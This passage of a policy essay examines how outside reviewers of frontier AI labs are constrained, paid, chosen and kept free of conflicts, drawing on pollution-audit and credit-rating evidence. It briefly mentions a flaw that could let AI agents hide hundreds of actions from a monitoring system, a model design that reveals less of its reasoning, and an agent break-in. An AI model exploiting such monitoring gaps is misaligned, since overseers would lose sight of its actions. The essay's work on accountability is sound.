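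OpenAI also keeps a list of employees Apollo Research may speak to. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other people. This helps when Apollo wants to interview a particular engineer, but not when an engineer wants to report a problem without the company finding out. Reviewers may most need to hear from such engineers.

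A list can prevent leaks by employees who don't know what they may share, but a short briefing for all staff would prevent many of the same leaks. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the briefing approach, since it excludes certain categories but otherwise encourages staff to talk.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's restrictions look more worrying because the company announced them six weeks after dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. All three had been pressing for more cooperation on safety across the industry, and two dealt with outside researchers in their work.

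The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni had campaigned for an agreement among labs not to build models whose reasoning humans couldn't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and that he then shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, which Greenblatt also worked on. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

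On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. About a week later the company dismissed them.

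OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were dismissed. OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

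The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and had reported opening one sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

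Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, and it may be reluctant to discuss former employees in public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the company had also dismissed a researcher in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. But if the three researchers' account is accurate, privacy and secrecy don't explain why OpenAI would not tell them in writing what they had done wrong.

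The firings will probably make employees more guarded with reviewers, whoever is right about them. In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a grievance, but the fear is easy to understand. If the company's main contact for an outside investigation can lose his job over how he talked to the investigators, a more junior engineer will probably say as little as possible.

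### What protection staff need

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on what employees may share with auditors, what they may not, and which channels they can use, including at least one that management can't read. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could discipline someone for breaking a specific rule without seeming to punish them for cooperating with auditors.

Employees also need private interviews and a promise that the reviewer won't tell the lab who said what. The contract between lab and reviewer should prohibit retaliation. A lab could be required to show its evidence to an independent person before dismissing anyone who has recently spoken to a reviewer. The lab could still dismiss a real leaker, but dismissing someone on a pretext would be much riskier.

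A private contract can't do all of this. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR called for much stronger whistleblower protections so that the public could be confident labs were following their own policies. California's Senate Bill 53, as passed that year, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators, so an engineer who reports the same problem to METR would have to rely mainly on the lab's goodwill or other employment law.

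Confidential reporting in aviation is a useful precedent. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who made them, except for crimes and accidents. AI labs have far fewer employees than the aviation industry, so removing a name may not hide who made a report. But a body other than the lab or its regulator could receive reports and combine them before passing them on.

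### The case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep some findings unpublished. The monitoring test at OpenAI revealed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed the flaw would have shown anyone who wanted to misuse those agents how to exploit it.

Trade secrets are also worth a great deal to companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations, and some people may be willing to steal them. Shortly before the dismissals, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. If labs expect outside reviews to reveal their methods, they will probably allow fewer.

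The best argument for letting labs limit what reviewers publish is that revealing a secret could make the whole industry more dangerous. After the story about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused, but he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Rivals might join such a race after learning only that a less readable design performs better.

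But reviewers need to know about that design for the same reason. It affects whether anyone can still monitor the model, so the argument supports hiding the details from the public and rivals, not from reviewers. Reviewers already have ways to keep such secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved have information about a non-public model, and they discuss it using codenames. METR's security lapses earlier in the year show that these precautions can fail, but that is a reason to improve the precautions or keep the material on the lab's premises.

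### Who could settle a dispute over redactions?

Even when a lab has good reasons to keep part of a review secret, someone outside the lab should also judge those reasons, because a deletion that keeps a dangerous method from the public can also spare the company embarrassment.

The lab could send the reviewer's full report to a regulator, so that someone with public authority would see it but rivals wouldn't. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag that large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. More basically, bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't choose them or send them away. Their reports usually stay confidential, but regulators can order the bank to change what it does. METR can publish much more than a bank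 examiner, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything.

Inspections in the nuclear industry are more public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants and publishes most inspection reports, while withholding sensitive security details. A similar system for AI would require a regulator with technical staff and very good security. Without those, a full report would mostly create another way for secrets to leak.

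A second cleared reader would be quicker to arrange. This person would compare the full report with the published version and say whether the redactions made it misleading. METR (2026) did something similar for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted version and assessing the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. Somebody else would have to do this for METR's own reports, preferably someone whom neither METR nor the lab had chosen alone.

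A second reader would have been particularly useful for METR's study of research acceleration. METR had already disclosed that Anthropic removed important evidence, but the public still needed a second opinion on whether that evidence supported METR's conclusions, especially its view that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Delayed release suits security flaws best. Software researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the details. The same approach would have worked for OpenAI's monitoring system. Delay is much less suitable for a finding that should influence a current decision, such as whether a lab has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, because the lab may have trained a new model within a few months. In that case the reviewer should publish the conclusion immediately and delay only the sensitive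 details.

An arbiter is the only one of these remedies that would necessarily take the final decision away from the lab. The procedure could be quite simple:

1. The lab identifies each passage it wants to remove and explains what harm publication would do.
2. The reviewer explains why readers need the passage.
3. Within a fixed time, the arbiter keeps it, removes it, delays it, or replaces it with a less detailed version.
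4. Meanwhile, the reviewer publishes the rest and marks the gap.

An arbiter might, for example, have let METR publish Anthropic's private figure of 1.97 but not the data behind it. For a new model architecture, it might allow only a statement that the design makes monitoring harder. If even that statement would encourage rivals to copy the design, the details could go to a regulator instead.

The arbiter would need technical knowledge and no financial interest in the outcome. It would also have to be cautious, because nobody can take back a published secret. A lab that expected to lose such disputes might show reviewers less. Reviewers would then need the right, which Transluce has at OpenAI, to say publicly what they asked to see and what the lab refused.

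## Who should pay the reviewer, and who should choose it?

Good publication terms protect a reviewer during one review, but its chances of being hired again depend on who pays and who chooses. A lab can currently choose and pay its own reviewer. Anthropic, for example, chose Accenture's Faculty as an evaluator and said it would fund the work directly.

The same company usually pays the reviewer and chooses it, so the two are easy to confuse, but they can be separated. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet each lab still decides whether to give it access. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants pay for their own pollution audits, but software picks the auditor.

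A lab that both chooses and pays its reviewer can look for a lenient one. If five firms offer compliance reviews, and a lab replaces the one it hired after that firm reports three breaches, all five learn that mild reports win business, even though nobody has offered a bribe or mentioned leniency. The lab can also bargain the fee down until the reviewer can afford only a quick look. If someone else chose the reviewer and the lab had to pay a fixed fee, the reviewer would not lose business by writing a harsh report.

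Illinois is about to make audits compulsory for large frontier developers, but the developers will still hire their own auditors. Under the state's Senate Bill 315, those with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### The Gujarat experiment

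*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) provides the best evidence on what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator for two years and studied all 473 plants that had to have environmental audits in two industrial regions.

Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the rules seemed strict. Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), well below the cost of three visits and the laboratory tests, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

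About half the plants stayed in this system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They came from colleges that were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the business.
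- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of engineers' readings of the same pollutant were above it. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' figures, 73%, fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

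The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

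The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also explain why the reforms probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no extra work.

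The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that nobody needed a long experiment to improve on it, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small engineering works. This makes the result less surprising, but it is still relevant to AI because a lab that hires and pays its own reviewer is using the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Rotation and the threat of decertification did not prevent widespread false reporting under the old system, while plants chose their own auditors.

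In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, so the state evidently thought it more important to stop them choosing their auditors than to stop them paying. But the experiment had also replaced direct payment with a central fund, so it doesn't prove that the state's cheaper version works as well.

### What credit ratings add

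A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's, a rival agency, had made the same change in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978.

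Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

The higher ratings look like bias, but they may instead have been more informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and that their warnings were more timely. This explanation fits Jiang and colleagues' pattern somewhat less well, although issuers with more at stake may also have told the agencies more. The debate continues in recent work such as *Credit Rating Inflation*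 (2025).

Charging the users of a rating doesn't guarantee neutrality either. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings favour the interests of the investors who pay for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating.

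The ratings evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned payment methods at random, and because a bond's true risk is harder to measure than pollution from a chimney. But it suggests a drawback to stopping labs from hiring their own reviewers, since a lab may show more to a firm it has hired and trusts. Reformers who take the choice away from the lab would therefore need to secure the reviewer's access by law or contract.

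### Five labs and a handful of reviewers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so a pollution auditor who lost one plant could find another. Frontier AI has about five leading labs and very few organisations that can review them in depth, which makes reviewers more dependent on each lab. If the five labs bought equal amounts of review, a firm that offended one would lose a fifth of its possible market.

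One advantage of concentration is that everyone notices a bad review and a firm's reputation matters more. Duflo and colleagues accept this but think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

A lottery would also achieve less where few reviewers are qualified. If only one organisation is competent to examine a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, a random draw will pick it every time. It would be more practical for an outside body to choose from the qualified reviewers, using a lottery where there are several. The lab could object to a reviewer on security grounds, but the outside body would rule on the objection.

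Assignments should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complex work such as financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn the client's books. A frontier lab's systems are at least as hard to learn. A single fixed term would give the reviewer that time without requiring it to win the lab's approval for renewal.

Back-checks would work well for factual claims. The lab could store an exact copy of each model it submits, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on that copy. The second team could also check a sample of records, for example to see whether managers approved a release before or after it happened. A government institute would be a natural choice for the second team because, like the engineers Gujarat used, it would have no stake in the audit market.

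Judgements are harder to check, because two competent reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk of a hidden tendency is low, and no later measurement is likely to settle the question soon. A second opinion would still be useful if the second reviewer wrote it before reading the first. But nobody should pay reviewers a bonus for agreeing, because each would then try to guess what the other was going to write.

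Whoever chooses the reviewer should also set a fee that covers the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough company-wide audit would cost $1 million or more. If a lab can pay $100,000 for a review that is also called an audit, it will get an unreliable one, as Gujarat's plants did for 24,000 rupees.

Other dangerous industries generally don't let companies choose their own reviewers. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the market. The paper supports letting companies choose their auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests standardised, and neither is true of frontier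 AI.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out the grey-box and white-box tests of models for critical risks themselves. Private firms could review governance and security under public supervision, and this work would include most compliance reviews. They describe how industries divide the work but do not measure which division works best, so their comparison supports a public role but doesn't prove it superior.

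### Who could cut off the money?

Every source of funding gives someone the power to stop it, and a reviewer will be tempted to keep that person happy.

| Source | Who could cut it off | What the reviewer may be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the reviewed lab | The lab, at the next renewal | Interpret vague rules in the lab's favour |
| Donations | Foundations and wealthy individuals | Study what donors worry about, and find it worrying |
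| A pooled fund or levy | The fund's board; also the labs, if they contribute voluntarily | Avoid conclusions that would upset the whole industry |
| Taxes | The legislature or the government of the day | Follow the government's priorities |
| Insurance premiums | The lab, by changing insurer | Judge insured losses carefully and neglect those above the policy limit |

CNBC reports that Anthropic justified paying Faculty by citing the urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that a reviewer must be able to publish an unfavourable report without wondering whether it will lose business.

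Money from investors only postpones this problem. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. The money gives it some freedom for now, but its investors will presumably want sales to grow.

METR relies on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, so its annual budget has not necessarily grown fivefold. In 2024 it spent $8.2 million, and no single source supplied as much as half of its revenue, according to Impala Digital's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. The new money will fund work including risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems, according to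 METR's *Updates*.

METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists who in 2024 provided about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) gives METR's share as about $17 million.

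Other nonprofits depend more visibly on one donor. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $451,000 in the same month. A donor that large can influence an organization without interfering, because staff know that losing its funding would force layoffs.

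Donors who fear AI may also prefer alarming results. METR's record is some evidence against such a bias, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low. A subtler problem is that a group funded by people worried about loss of control will naturally study that, and may never check whether a lab follows its rules on other risks, such as biological weapons.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from labs. A thief used up about $600,000 worth of donated credits this year, which gives some idea of the value of this support. A lab that withdrew its credits could make METR's research much more expensive or force METR to run fewer tests. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, lists the labs' support among METR's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. A law could solve this fairly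 easily by requiring labs to supply models free for approved reviews, so that the credits were no longer a favour.

Barnes also writes there that fundraising limits recruitment because AI companies pay so much. An underfunded reviewer may be independent but unable to hire anyone who understands the systems it reviews.

With tax funding, reviewers wouldn't depend on labs or donors for money, but they still might not get the access they need. Britain's AI Security Institute has considerable expertise, yet it couldn't verify the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. A publicly funded reviewer is also exposed to politics. Donald Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so his administration seems unlikely to fund inspectors generously. And if a government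 bought a stake in a lab, it would profit from the company it was supposed to check.

Size is another obstacle. Stein and colleagues give a rough estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI directly. By comparison, METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no lab could reward or punish its own reviewer. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million based on figures available in July 2025. The researchers note that this is in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies.

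The same percentage would raise much more now. The four largest cloud companies expected to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post on industry-funded regulation. If all of that counted, 0.05% would be about $360 million a year. Not all of it is spending on general-purpose AI, but if even a fifth counted, 0.05% would raise as much in a year as METR's recent commitments.

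An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, rotate those who work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference. Rotation should work better here than it did in Gujarat, because assessors would get their next assignment from the fund rather than from another company looking for a lenient assessor.

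One objection is that the labs would still supply most of the money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying, and if several stop at once, the fund closes. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding, but the Forum represents the labs. A compulsory levy would answer most of this objection if the law set the rate and the labs didn't appoint the board.

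The fund could also become too powerful. If it were the only buyer of reviews, reviewers would have to please its board, and a board with fixed ideas about AI risk could exclude anyone who disagreed. The fund could reduce that danger by publishing its reasons for each selection and reserving some money for methods it hadn't approved in advance. Donors could also keep supporting reviewers outside the fund.

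Capital spending is a slightly awkward basis for the charge, because a lab that rents its computing power may own few data centres. A charge based on total spending on computing for AI development would treat the companies more evenly. None of these problems seems serious enough to rule out the plan, and it has a clear advantage over donations because its budget would grow with the industry.

### Hassabis's standards body

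On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokerages fund FINRA, and Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for the AI body.

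Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the assessment could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. The longest review Hassabis suggests would last about 21 working days, barely more than the EU Code's minimum of 20.

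The proposal was popular in the industry. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among others. Within days the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a release, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this agency to the US aviation regulator.

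If there were only one review body, a lab that disliked its reviewer could not switch to another. But the labs could still influence that body together. Tech Trenches points out that the labs would fund it and help design its first tests, while the plan sets no date for tests developed independently of them. The blog calls for public funding and independent secret tests from the start.

FINRA's record also raises doubts about industry-funded self-regulation. Member firms paid $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024 as regulatory revenue. The law professor Andrew Tuch read its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share or bond offering. Tuch called this self-regulation a failure. The low number isn't conclusive, since it could partly reflect good conduct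 or action by other authorities, and investment banking is only part of what FINRA oversees. Still, six years without a case in those core areas is hard to find reassuring.

Hassabis offers a partial answer: a board of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, not lab executives, with the government supervising it. That should help, but FINRA has thousands of member firms with different interests, while the AI body would depend on a handful of companies that could easily agree on what they wanted. Compulsory dues at a rate set by law would reduce the companies' influence, because no lab could lower its payment by complaining. The body should also have its own secret tests before it certifies anything. With those changes, industry money would be much less of a problem.

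### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI published by AI Frontiers, criticises bills under which developers would typically select and pay licensed private verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged a risk. Supporters of private verification argue that verifiers understand the technology better than agencies do and can update their standards faster.

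The law would require a lab to hold insurance against harm its models cause to others. An insurer would examine the lab's tests and safeguards, or hire specialists to do so, before setting a price. It would charge a careless lab more and could refuse to cover it. If the insurer approved weak safeguards and the model then caused damage, the insurer would have to pay the victims. An ordinary auditor that makes the same mistake may lose only its reputation, and may even keep the lab as a client.

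The lab would still choose and pay the insurer, so it could look for a lenient one. Leniency would cost the insurer money if accidents were frequent enough to reveal its mistakes. But if disasters were rare, a lenient insurer could undercut careful competitors for ten years and look successful until the first large claim.

Insurers also have little reason to worry about damage beyond the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 billion, and a lab has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. If a better review halved the risk, it would save society $250 million a year on average and the insurer $5 million. The insurer would refuse to pay $20 million for that review, even though it would be well worth the cost to society. A higher limit would narrow the gap, but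 no insurer is likely to offer unlimited cover for the harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

Koivula and Tlaie see a role for insurance too, though they warn that AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global and systemic. They also think insurance would need strong liability laws, because an insurer won't have to pay if courts can't establish who was responsible for the harm. Insurers normally keep their assessments confidential, so the public would learn from them only if the law required publication.

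Insurance has worked well for more contained dangers. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. Boilers were numerous and an explosion did limited damage, so insurers could compare their predictions with what happened. Break-ins by AI agents, such as the one at Hugging Face, may be similar enough that insurers could price the risk and pay for useful reviews. An engineered pandemic is too different, so a review of that risk needs a payer who cares about the whole loss.

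## Which ties should disqualify a reviewer?

Changing who pays the reviewer doesn't remove its other ties to the lab. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was studying the speed of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. METR took no money from Anthropic, but the evaluator still had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Other reviewers own shares in labs, used to work for them, or sell them services. Conflict-of-interest rules determine which of these ties a reviewer must give up and which it only has to disclose.

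### Five threats to independence

The most obvious threat is a financial interest. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of a lab's shares, and a critical report would delay a product and cut the share price by 5%. Publishing the report would cost the reviewer $100,000. The usual remedy is to ban reviewers from holding shares in the company under review and from accepting fees that depend on the result.

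A reviewer may also have to judge its own work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001, and had also taken over some of its internal auditing. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position who finds a faulty control may have to admit that colleagues approved it, and may lose the other contracts. Audit rules therefore limit what else an auditor can sell to the same client.

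Familiarity is a less visible tie. An engineer who leaves a lab and then reviews its monitoring system may be checking the work of friends, and may accept an explanation that a stranger would question. A cooling-off period stops people from reviewing a former employer for a fixed time after they leave. Rotation replaces a reviewer after a set number of years, before the relationship with the lab becomes too comfortable.

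Hope of future business or employment can influence a reviewer before any benefit arrives, as with the METR evaluator's job talks. The standard response for an individual is recusal, or withdrawing from the review or from the decisions the tie could affect. A cooling-off period after the review also helps, because it prevents the lab from immediately rewarding a friendly reviewer with a job. For a firm, a cap on the share of income from one client limits how much it can lose by offending that client.

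Fear of losing access is a particular problem in AI because reviewers can do little without the labs' permission. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and labs as lopsided. Rules about reviewers' shares and jobs don't change this dependence. Company law offers a partial remedy. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, who can respond publicly. Labs could have the same duty when they drop a reviewer.

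A public register of interests makes the other rules easier to enforce, since nobody can demand a recusal over a tie they don't know about.

### Three sets of rules

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, borrows many of its conflict rules from finance. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, is a voluntary standard with a checklist that evaluators fill in about themselves. The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. US company audit law consists mainly of the securities regulator's rules and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse.

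| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | AEF-1 | US company audit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the reviewed company | Lead auditors may hold none directly; other team members disclose theirs | Disclosure | Banned for the firm, the audit team, and their spouses and dependants |
| Other paid work for the company | Strict separation between auditing and consulting | Disclosure of financial dependence | Banned for listed services, including bookkeeping and internal audit |
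| Changing sides | Cooling-off periods in both directions, of unspecified length | Asks about simultaneous employment | One year before a member of the audit team can take a senior financial reporting job at the client |
| Income from one client | No material dependence; a 10–15% cap may be too strict for AI | Disclosure of financial dependence | No fixed percentage in the statute |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Banned |

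Audit law also makes the lead partner leave the engagement after five years and stay away for another five, although the firm can continue. The main difference is that audit law prohibits many ties that AEF-1 only requires evaluators to disclose.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 doesn't even get disclosure right. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left such a job last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

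METR's job-talks case shows this weakness. Its checklist accurately recorded no simultaneous employment, and METR disclosed the job talks separately. AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator will reveal more than the specific question demands, but a less careful one can fill in the checklist and stop there. Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist didn't mention the recent employment. Another had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, then coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

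AEF-1 also bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly prohibit control by a competitor. A competitor's shareholders also have a financial interest in the review, because they may benefit from a harsh report. American cardiology associations handle this better when they write treatment guidelines. They count ties to any company that makes a competing product as conflicts of interest, and let a panel member with such ties discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

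Bak-Coleman's complaint about relatives is less convincing. In an invented example, an evaluator gives his shares in a lab to his sister, and nothing on the AEF-1 checklist specifically covers them. For ordinary shareholdings, US audit law also focuses on spouses and dependants, and covers siblings mainly when the stake is large. But reviewers shouldn't be able to get around a ban by giving shares to a relative just before the review.

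The AI Evaluator Forum has since taken a firmer position on reviewers who work inside labs. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) prohibits a lab from owning or governing the evaluator's organisation, and prohibits any other significant commercial business between the two. These conditions appear in an open letter with no means of enforcement.

Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, much as labs write their own safety frameworks. The forum has twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes how the same people move between evaluators, funders and labs. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for evaluators. Evaluators know the practical problems better than most outsiders, but someone else should decide whether their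 rules are strict enough. The EU may eventually do so. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held on the subject.

### Why accounting rules do not fit AI exactly

An accountant can have a full career without owning shares in a client, but AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares of the lab that employs them and keep those shares when they leave. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding everyone who holds such shares could leave too few qualified auditors. Many labs are private companies, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly. A stock market listing, such as the one Anthropic has planned, should make selling easier, although former employees may have to wait some months after the listing.

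Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no direct equity in the lab they are auditing, and that everyone else on the team disclose what they hold. This is a sensible compromise, but the ban for leads should cover shares in every frontier lab, because otherwise someone with most of their savings in Anthropic could lead the audit of OpenAI.

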